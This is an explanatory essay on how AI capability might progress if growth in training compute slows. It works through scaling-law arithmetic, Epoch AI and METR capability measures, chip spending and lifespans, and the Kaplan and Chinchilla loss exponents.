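# AI capability progress when growth in computing power slows

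## Compute, capability and what a slowdown means

AI systems have become more capable at a fairly steady pace since the early 2020s, while the computing power, or compute, used to train the largest of them has grown severalfold each year. *Trends in AI* is a running record kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. As of November 2026, it shows that compute for training the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

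Capability rose by 14 points each year while training compute grew about fivefold each year. Better methods produced part of that gain, so compute doesn't account for all of it, but the record includes no year without this growth in compute to show how capability would progress in its absence.

The computing power used to train the largest AI models can't grow fivefold a year for long, because it costs money. Five more years at that pace would make the largest training run about 3,000 times bigger. The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues that scaling will become difficult around 2030, after which it would cost trillions of dollars, and that AI progress would slow along with compute. The size of that slowdown is disputed, as is which limit will come first. The usual candidates are money, chip output and electricity, all expected to limit growth well before the laws of physics do. The *International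 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) considers it plausible that progress to 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically.

### Units and kinds of compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. It estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the 67-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 1.8 orders of magnitude, and a fivefold increase is about 0.7.

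Training compute, in the narrow sense, is the compute used in the final run that produces a named model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas at many scales before that run, and much of it produces models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final runs of released models. They found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs made up 23% of the total at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

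Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model when people use it. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 compute costs at $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for research and development. Inference compute also affects capability directly, because a reasoning model often does better on a hard problem when it can generate more intermediate steps.

A shift between these uses can easily look like a slowdown. GPT-5 scored well above GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index, although its final training run was smaller. But Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, including experiments, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

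Physical compute also leaves out improvements in method. Effective compute includes them by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). A developer doubles its compute and also finds algorithms that reach the same performance with half as much, so its effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers", a term that Cotra (2026) adopts in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute is easier to define than to measure, because no single test can settle whether models of very different ability have "the same performance".

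### Logarithmic and power-law returns

Returns to compute are logarithmic when each doubling adds the same amount of capability. Suppose that a doubling adds 3 points to an index. A model at 130 points goes to 133 with twice the compute and to 136 with four times. In symbols,

capability = a + b × log₂(compute),

where b is the gain per doubling. Each step costs as much extra compute as all the compute used up to that point. These are strongly diminishing returns, but they have no built-in ceiling.

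Power-law returns mean that each doubling multiplies the result by a fixed factor:

result = k × compute^e.

The exponent e is the elasticity, the percentage by which the result changes when compute rises by one percent. With e = 0.5, doubling compute multiplies the result by about 1.4, so a system that could handle 60-minute tasks could then handle tasks of about 85 minutes.

Power-law and logarithmic returns to compute can describe the same set of models. The logarithm of a power law is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, so if capability measured in minutes follows a power law, the logarithm of those minutes shows logarithmic returns. If compute grows exponentially, capability curves upward over time when plotted in minutes and follows a straight line when plotted in the logarithm of minutes. Some disagreements about whether AI progress is "exponential" or "linear" result from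 this choice of scale.

### Three ways of measuring capability

The simplest measure is a percentage score on a fixed test. It runs into a floor and a ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the score of a model m on a test b with an S-shaped curve,

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the test's difficulty, α_b the steepness of the curve, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. With a steepness of 1, further equal steps in capability take the score to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3 while the underlying progress stays constant, so a flattening score near the top of a test is poor evidence of a slowdown.

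An index avoids the ceiling on any single test's scores by combining many tests. Ho and colleagues fitted their curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, estimating every model's capability and every test's difficulty together. The fit used neither release dates nor compute, but the estimated capabilities of the leading models still rose linearly over time. Their training compute grew exponentially over the same years, so the index rose roughly with the logarithm of compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In Epoch AI's published scores, the frontier rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

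METR's time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then fits a curve for each agent relating the chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, which was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's running time, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

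Time horizons grow exponentially. METR (2026) calculates a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days for models since 2023. The faster rate is roughly a sevenfold rise each year. On a logarithmic scale, this growth is a straight line and agrees fairly well with the index. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

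Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by how well each predicted later models. On the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single line fitted best. Progress was therefore steady until 2024, when it sped up, and then steady at the faster pace, at least in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

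The break may be two separate accelerations, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, perhaps with the same cause. The blogger nostalgebraist observed in November 2026, in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the earlier break was mostly OpenAI's. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in capability, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. It adds that the 2024 acceleration could be an artefact common to the index and the time horizon, in which case their agreement would confirm little. This objection is a fair reason not to treat 14 points as a fixed amount of capability, but it matters less when comparing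 the same measure before and after a change in compute growth, provided the tests still separate the best models.

### The four factors behind a training run

The compute in one training run is a product:

training compute = spending on chips × price-performance × share of chips given to the run × duration.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys. Suppose a hypothetical developer has $5 billion of chips, and each dollar's worth delivers 10¹⁰ FLOP per second in practice. If the developer gives a fifth of the chips to one run for 100 days, the run uses about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly four times as much as GPT-4's. Because the factors multiply, so do their growth rates. In Epoch AI's figures, the cost of a frontier run has grown 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, and the product is close to the observed fivefold yearly growth in training compute. The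 cost figure already includes longer runs and larger shares of the chips, since both make a run more expensive.

Two of the factors have a fixed limit, since neither the share of a developer's computing power used for final training runs nor its share of the world's chips can exceed 100%. If a developer in OpenAI's position in 2024 had moved its entire research and development budget from experiments into final runs, it would have made a one-time tenfold gain, equal to less than a year and a half of growth at the recent pace. It would also have had no experiments to help it decide what to train. A company can instead take a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already used 10% to 15% of working AI compute at the end of 2025.

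The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer that starts early must use the chips and methods available then, while a rival that starts later gets better ones. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the combined improvement is 4.05-fold a year. A run that lasts T years and must end on a given date then yields effective compute proportional to T ÷ 4.05^T. This peaks at T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which is Epoch's median estimate of 8.6 months.

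On current trends, frontier training runs would reach that length around May 2027, though Epoch's 90% interval is August 2025 to September 2029. If duration then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would have to spend more.

Spending and price-performance have no such fixed stopping point. A company's spending can outgrow the economy for years, as long as revenue and investors support it, but not indefinitely. Price-performance depends on the chip industry and improves much more slowly than frontier compute has grown. It can keep improving after spending levels off, so an end to the spending boom would not by itself stop compute growth.

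### Four meanings of "slowdown"

People use "slowdown" for quite different paths of compute. Each path in the table starts with a largest training run of size 1. The factor of two, the yearly addition of one and the halving are only examples.

| Path of compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recent pace (five times a year) | 5 | 25 | 125 | about 10 million |
| Slower exponential (twice a year) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
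| Linear growth (one more unit a year) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Constant level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut (to half, then level) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If exponential growth slows, compute still multiplies every year, but by a smaller factor. Under linear growth, compute rises by a fixed amount each year, so the percentage gain shrinks. If that amount equals the starting level, the gain falls from 100% in the first year to 10% in the tenth. If compute stays constant, developers can still train new models, but the largest training run doesn't grow, so any improvement has to come from better methods or a different use of the same machines. If compute is cut, the largest run shrinks, as might happen after a financial crash or under a law limiting training.

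In online debate, "linear" often refers to slower exponential growth in compute. Writers who expect AI to settle into "slower linear progress" in the 2030s usually mean that capability will rise in a straight line with a lower slope, because it rises with the logarithm of compute, and compute will still grow exponentially but at a lower rate. Truly linear growth in compute would be a much sharper slowdown, and under logarithmic returns capability would then rise more and more slowly.

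In the slowdowns known so far, compute has kept growing exponentially, but at a lower rate. Epoch AI found that growth in the compute of the ten largest models slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year, although the date and size of the change depend on how one treats two unusually large game-playing systems. More recently, growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold.

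At the end of 2026, frontier compute is still growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Capability has not visibly stalled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

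## What the arithmetic implies when compute growth slows

Some consequences of a slowdown follow from the shape of the returns alone, before anyone measures how large the returns are. Take logarithmic returns again, with K for capability, C for compute and ln for the natural logarithm:

K = a + b ln C.

If compute multiplies by a factor g every year from a starting level C₀, then C = C₀gᵗ after t years, and

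K = a + b ln C₀ + (b ln g) × t.

Capability rises linearly over time, by b ln g a year, as long as compute keeps multiplying by g each year. If compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, the yearly gain in capability halves, because ln 2 is half of ln 4.

If compute instead grows by a fixed amount r each year, then C = C₀ + rt, and the rate of progress is

dK/dt = b × r ÷ (C₀ + rt).

After enough years, the starting level hardly matters and the rate is close to b ÷ t. Capability then rises with the logarithm of time, so the years from 10 to 100 bring about as much progress as the years from 1 to 10. The long-run rate does not depend on r. An industry that builds twice as many chips each year as another ends up ahead by a fixed b ln 2, but its later pace is almost the same.

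### A worked example

Suppose that compute quadruples every year until it reaches a level of 1. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that frontier training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year, so this rate is near the low end of actual growth. In the last year of the boom, developers add 0.75, taking compute from 0.25 to 1. They then keep adding 0.75 every year, as much as in the best year of the boom.

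Ten years later compute stands at 1 + 10 × 0.75 = 8.5, a gain of 0.93 orders of magnitude. The old pace added 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, so the ten years deliver about 1.5 years' worth of progress at that pace. Most of this progress comes early. The first year brings 40% of an old year's progress, the second 26%, the fifth 12% and the tenth 7%. After 20 years compute reaches 16, which is two quadruplings, or two years of progress at the old pace.

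The slope b cancels out of this comparison, so ten years of constant additions raise capability about 1.5 times as much as one quadrupling of compute, however much a quadrupling adds. The slowdown is sharper if compute grew faster before the break. Ten years of constant additions match 1.4 years of progress at the old rate if compute had been growing fivefold a year, and 2.6 years if it had been growing twofold.

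### Flat spending is a slower exponential

If spending stays constant, the amount of computing power added each year still grows, because chips improve and the same money buys more. Suppose spending stays flat from the moment compute reaches 1, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before. The additions are 1.05 in the first year, 1.47 in the second and about 21.7 in the tenth. Compute after ten years is about 74, a gain of 1.87 orders of magnitude, which would have taken about 3.1 years at the old pace.

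Compute roughly doubles in the first of those years, then grows 72% in the second and 41% in the tenth. Its growth rate approaches 40% a year and stays near that level as long as chips keep improving. Capability therefore rises linearly again, at about a quarter of its old slope (ln 1.4 ÷ ln 4 = 0.24).

Linear growth requires adding the same amount of computing power every year. If chips improve 1.4 times a year, spending would have to fall by 29% every year, to under 4% of its starting level after a decade. The linear path is therefore reasonable if chips stop improving, or if budgets happen to fall fast enough to cancel the improvement, but it is too pessimistic if investors only stop increasing their budgets while chips keep improving.

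The 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates how much growth in AI computing power would slow if spending stopped rising. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The system planned for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips and about 160 times the computing speed, an increase by a factor of 3.55 a year. If that trend continued to 2028, a system would cost about $140 billion and be about 2,000 times as fast as the one from 2022. If spending then stayed at that level, computing speed would grow only as fast as price-performance, by a factor of 1.4 a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

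A commenter on the essay reached a milder result by starting from chip output instead of money. He multiplied yearly growth in improvement per unit of chip area by growth in the area produced, and his long-run guesses of 1.2 and 1.3 give 1.56-fold growth a year. In the worked example, replacing 1.4 with 1.56 raises compute after ten years from 74 to about 177, but raises progress only from the equivalent of 3.1 years at the old pace to 3.7. The two also discussed chipmakers' profit margins, which might collapse once demand stops growing. The essay's author replied that removing them would cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, which is a small gain on a logarithmic scale and would save under three of the 22 years.

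### Chips that wear out

So far we have assumed that chips last forever. Limiting their life to five years makes almost no difference during the boom, because when compute quadruples every year, chips more than five years old provide only about a thousandth of total compute.

Nvidia's installed base shows the same effect at a lower growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019. The A100 generation's share of that total fell from 87% at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later. Almost all of those chips were still installed, and their combined computing power had risen slightly, but the next generation's had grown about a hundredfold.

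If yearly additions stay constant and chips don't improve, compute stops growing once developers scrap as much as they install. Developers install 0.75 each year and scrap it after five years, so the stock can never hold more than five years of additions and levels off at 5 × 0.75 = 3.75. It reaches that level in the fourth year, after about one year's worth of progress at the old pace. To keep the stock growing by 0.75 a year, developers would also have to replace old chips, so their yearly purchases would need to double by the fifth year and triple by the tenth.

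Chip wear-out matters much less when spending is flat but chips keep improving, because the chips that wear out are always the weakest ones. If chips last five years, compute after ten years is about 62 instead of 74, a loss equal to little more than a tenth of a year of growth at the old pace.

How long AI chips last is disputed. A SpaceDaily report describes critics, including the investor Michael Burry, who put a chip's realistic life at two or three years. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years. The report also mentions a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. As evidence for longer lives, the blogger Sean Goedecke notes that Google claims to run eight-year-old chips at full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. In the example, a two-year life gives a ceiling of 1.5 and an eight-year life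 gives a ceiling of 6. If chips fail at random at 9% a year and nobody repairs them, the ceiling is about 8.3, and the stock takes decades to approach it.

Operators can also retire chips that still work. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton CITP, considers a data centre with a fixed electricity supply. Newer chips do more work per watt, so an old chip takes up power that a new one could use better, and past a certain point it is not worth running. A limit on power therefore shortens chips' useful lives only when better chips are available to replace them, so it doesn't lower the ceiling in the same way as physical failure.

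### Stock, flow and the size of one run

In these examples, "compute" has meant the stock of working chips, measured by its combined speed in operations per second. The flow is the number of operations the stock performs in a year, and a training run uses part of it.

Epoch AI's count of the world's stock of AI computing power passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations (FLOP) a year. Running 100,000 of them at that speed for three and a half months would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the yearly total. The hypothetical $140 billion system for 2028 in *Slowdown After 2028* would be about as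 fast as the entire January 2026 stock.

Epoch AI finds that the world's stock of computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Those runs have therefore used a larger share of the world's flow each year, by using a larger share of the chips or by running longer.

A stock of computing hardware that has stopped growing still performs the same number of operations every year. Developers can use it to train another model of the same size and run more experiments, and the knowledge they gain from those experiments accumulates.

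The size of one run may also grow more slowly than the stock. The figure of 8.5 assumes that a developer can use old and new chips together. If frontier runs use only the latest year's chips, they stay the same size while yearly additions are constant. If spending is flat and chips improve 1.4-fold a year, runs become 29 times larger in ten years, which would have taken about 2.4 years at the old pace. Real practice lies somewhere between using all chips and using only the latest. Epoch AI tracks a chip's ["frontier lifespan"], the time from its release to the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest, and developers can keep using a chip to serve users long after that.

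### How the measure changes the picture

The same path of compute looks different on different measures. For example, a test might have an S-shaped score, on which a model scores 50% when compute reaches 1 and a year of progress at the old pace multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.72. Like any S-shaped score, it flattens near 100% even if compute keeps quadrupling.

METR's time horizon has no such upper limit. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate from two families of language models that the horizon follows a power law in training compute, with an elasticity of 0.454 when algorithms stay fixed. If compute grows by a constant amount each year, the horizon after t years is then proportional to (1 + 0.75t)^0.454, which grows a little more slowly than the square root of time. The horizon doubles about 1.4 times in ten years,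 compared with about 9 times if compute had kept quadrupling each year. The first doubling takes nearly five years and the second takes another 22.

The table compares the paths after ten years, with algorithms fixed and a starting horizon of two hours.

| Path | Compute | Years at the old pace | Test score | Time horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quadrupling continues | about 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | about 1,080 hours |
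| Flat spending, chips improve 1.4-fold a year | 74 | 3.1 | 96% | 14 hours |
| Same, with five-year chip life | 62 | 3.0 | 95% | 13 hours |
| Constant additions | 8.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 5.3 hours |
| Same, with five-year chip life | 3.75 | 1.0 | 72% | 3.6 hours |

With flat spending, the test score ends up four points lower than with continued quadrupling, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. The time horizon ends up shorter by a factor of nearly 80.

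The table leaves out improvements in method, which matter a good deal. At an elasticity of 0.454, quadrupling compute every year doubles the horizon about every 13 months. Over METR's whole record, the horizon has doubled about every six and a half months, so compute growth would account for only about half of the doublings.

### Gaps between developers: meek and mighty metrics

Two papers from a group at MIT examine this dependence on the measure, although they address a different question, namely whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the leaders.

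Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose investment grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text, where lower is better. With C now standing for effective compute, they use

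loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155.

The first term is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Since both developers approach the same floor, the gap between them first grows and then shrinks. It peaks after

T = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) ÷ ln(g_h g_a)] ÷ (α ln g_i)

years, where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and the leader's investment, and α is the exponent 0.155. These values put the peak at about 3.3 years, with a gap of about 0.2. After ten years the leader has over 300,000 times as much compute, but the gap has fallen below 0.1. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, moves the peak to around ten years.

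Gundlach and colleagues also tried slowing the leader's investment, or stopping its growth after five years, and found that the gap in loss hardly changed. By then the leader's loss is already close to the floor and can't fall much further, so this result is weak evidence that a compute slowdown hardly matters. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a demanding knowledge test, models that were cheap to run converged with the best ones, but for models with few parameters the gap stayed constant or widened.

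The sequel, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, generalises the argument to any measure P(C) that is smooth and never falls as compute rises. They compare two developers whose effective compute grows by factors b and a each year, with b larger than a and both above 1. A metric is "meek" if, for every such pair, the gap

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

shrinks to zero as time goes on. Otherwise it is "mighty".

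Every metric with an upper bound is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A metric without an upper bound, if its growth is regular enough, is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is, P(C) ÷ log log C goes to zero as C grows.

The boundary lies at log log C because the logarithm of exponential growth is linear. Suppose one developer's compute grows fourfold a year and the other's 1.4-fold. The logarithms of their compute then rise by about 1.39 and 0.34 a year, so the gap between the logarithms widens forever, but their ratio settles at about 4.1. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference of about 1.4. If capability grows as log log C, the gap in capability therefore settles at a constant, and if capability grows more slowly than log log C, the gap closes.

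Log log C grows extremely slowly. The logarithmic capability scale K and power laws like the time horizon both grow far faster, so both are mighty. Fogelson and colleagues show how a small change of question can change whether a skill is mighty. One software engineer checks an AI agent's code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each batch. Another wants the agent to handle the longest possible task at an acceptable error rate. The advantage of the most expensive model eventually fades on the first engineer's measure because it cannot exceed 100%, while the second engineer's measure has no limit.

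The two measures can describe the same model. If a task has n independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the longest task that succeeds half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. That is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. A small improvement in a nearly perfect score can therefore double the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

The amount of compute needed to halve the error rate is less clear. Fogelson and colleagues estimate about 90 times as much, using the standard relation between compute and loss. Halving the error would then take a little over three years if compute quadruples annually, about ten and a half years if spending stays flat, and about 119 years if the same amount of compute is added each year. But an elasticity of 0.454 implies that 4.6 times the compute is enough to double the time horizon. If the time horizon is the inverse of this error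 rate, the two figures conflict. Either errors on real tasks fall much faster than the loss formula implies, or the steps in a task are far from independent, which would be the case if agents notice and repair their mistakes.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the classification stays the same if the two developers' compute grows as different powers of time, such as t and t², instead of exponentially, though convergence then takes longer. The result doesn't cover two developers who each add a constant amount of compute every year, because their compute grows as the same power of time. The gap between them on a logarithmic scale approaches a constant. If one adds ten times as much each year as the other, its lead approaches about 1.7 quadruplings.

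None of these theorems gives the pace of a single developer. A leader that adds a constant amount each period slows roughly as 1/t on the logarithmic scale, even though its scale is still very large. A bounded metric can barely move while the leader's underlying capability rises as fast as ever. Whether developers converge or one keeps a lasting lead is therefore poor evidence of whether the frontier has slowed.

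### What deduction cannot settle

The slope b cancels out of the worked example only if it is the same before and after the break. If returns diminish faster at larger scales, the example is too optimistic. The slope also determines how much capability 1.5 years of progress represents. Ho and colleagues estimated slopes of 0.12 to 0.20 on their capability scale within three generations of Meta's Llama models, with an average of 0.168. At the average slope, ten years of constant additions would raise capability by 0.36 units, about two-thirds of the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

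The arithmetic also can't tell us when compute growth will slow. One more year of quadrupling takes compute from 1 to 4, a level that constant yearly additions of 0.75 would take four years to reach, so a small error in the date of the slowdown matters a good deal. Progress may also slow later than compute growth does. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make good use of the machines they already have.

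The largest unknown is whether algorithms keep improving when compute growth slows. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year at constant training compute, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. Quadrupling compute adds about 0.23. If compute grew by a constant amount each year for ten years while algorithms kept adding 0.3 units a year, total progress would be about 63% of what it would have been under continued quadrupling. If algorithms stopped improving when the slowdown began, it would be about 7%. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute drives improvement in algorithms, and derive that halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

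## Measured returns to compute in families of language models

Methods have improved while training compute has grown, so comparing this year's best model with last year's cannot separate their effects. Researchers therefore compare models within a family, which share an architecture, kind of training text and training procedure, and differ only in size or length of training run. Differences in their results then come mainly from compute. The slope of the line through those results is the return to compute with algorithms held fixed, which the worked examples above took as given.

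### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

The best-known early measurements came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a developer who divides compute well between model size and data, they found that

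loss = k × C^−0.050.

Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. The loss also followed power laws in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. The compute trend showed no visible flattening over eight orders of magnitude, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer can use a given amount of compute for a larger model or for more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

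Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule, the timetable by which a model's adjustments shrink during training, for every run. They had then read off results partway through, when the adjustments were still large, and this made short runs look worse than they need be. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted

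loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first term is a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would make errors. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. On this evidence, size and data should grow in equal proportion.

Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test advice about how to divide compute between model size and training text. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. The measured return to compute therefore depends on how the compute is used.

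If the developer always chooses the best split, the formula depends on compute alone. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the derivation. With α and β for the exponents on size and data, the result is

loss = floor + k × C^−κ, where κ = αβ ÷ (α + β).

The unrounded Chinchilla exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give κ = 0.155. This is the value that Gundlach and colleagues used for their "meek" developers.

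### Why one estimate is a million and the other is 90

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws describe extremely poor returns. In the compute chart of Kaplan and colleagues, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a million times. This matches the exponent, because a loss that falls as the 0.05 power of compute takes 20 doublings to halve, and 2²⁰ is about a million. Ord measures accuracy as 1 ÷ loss, so accuracy grows only as the twentieth root of compute. He also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He argues that in most fields, needing such increases for each visible improvement would be a sign that the approach was failing.

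The 90-fold increase in compute that Fogelson and colleagues use for halving a model's errors comes from the Chinchilla exponent, since 2^(1 ÷ 0.155) is about 88. Ord's figure differs mainly because it is for halving the total loss, whereas theirs is for halving only the reducible loss, the part above the floor.

Suppose a model has a total loss of 2.0, made up of a floor of 1.69 and a reducible loss of 0.31. With 88 times the compute, the reducible loss halves to about 0.155, and the total falls by only 8%, to 1.845. No amount of compute could halve the total to 1.0, because that is below the floor.

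The two laws differ less than their exponents do. Under the Chinchilla formula, one percent more compute lowers the total loss by 0.155% times the reducible share of that loss. At a total loss of 2.5, the reducible share is about a third, so the loss falls by 0.05%, the same as in Kaplan's law. At a total loss of 2.0, it falls by only 0.024%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different texts and tokenized them differently.

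Ord observes that the Chinchilla curve bends, so returns are even worse than a power law. This is true of the total loss because of the floor. But 1 ÷ loss is a harsh measure of accuracy, because loss is already logarithmic. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.25%, and a loss of 3 corresponds to 5%. The same millionfold increase in compute therefore made the right token about 20 times as probable.

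Ord accepts that AI has improved impressively over time, and that its economic value may scale better than its accuracy. His main point is that steady progress has required compute to multiply, which cannot continue forever. This holds on either measure of loss.

### Later estimates of the exponent

The figure of 90 is uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The new fit had a higher floor, 1.82, and larger exponents. One of the original lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) used separate experiments and found an exponent of about 0.1 once the fit included a floor.

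| Estimate | What halves | Exponent | Fall per doubling of compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kaplan and colleagues | total loss | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times |
| *Resolving Discrepancies* | reducible loss | about 0.1 | 7% | about 1,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | reducible loss | 0.155 | 10% | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | reducible loss | 0.178 | 12% | 49 times |

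The last three rows range from 49 to about 1,000 because small changes in an exponent greatly change how much compute a halving takes. They change the effect of a slowdown less. In the earlier example, ten years of constant additions raised compute 8.5-fold. With exponents from 0.1 to 0.178, this would lower the reducible loss by 19% to 32%, while ten more years of quadrupling would lower it by 75% to 91%.

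Work from 2026 has refined the formula without overturning it. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Chinchilla exponents with the way Kaplan and colleagues let size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, its errors in predicting larger models were about a third as large as the Chinchilla formula's. Predictions far outside the fitted range matter most here, and for those its advantage was large in one comparison and almost nil in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if researchers tune them carefully, but that extrapolating from them requires caution.

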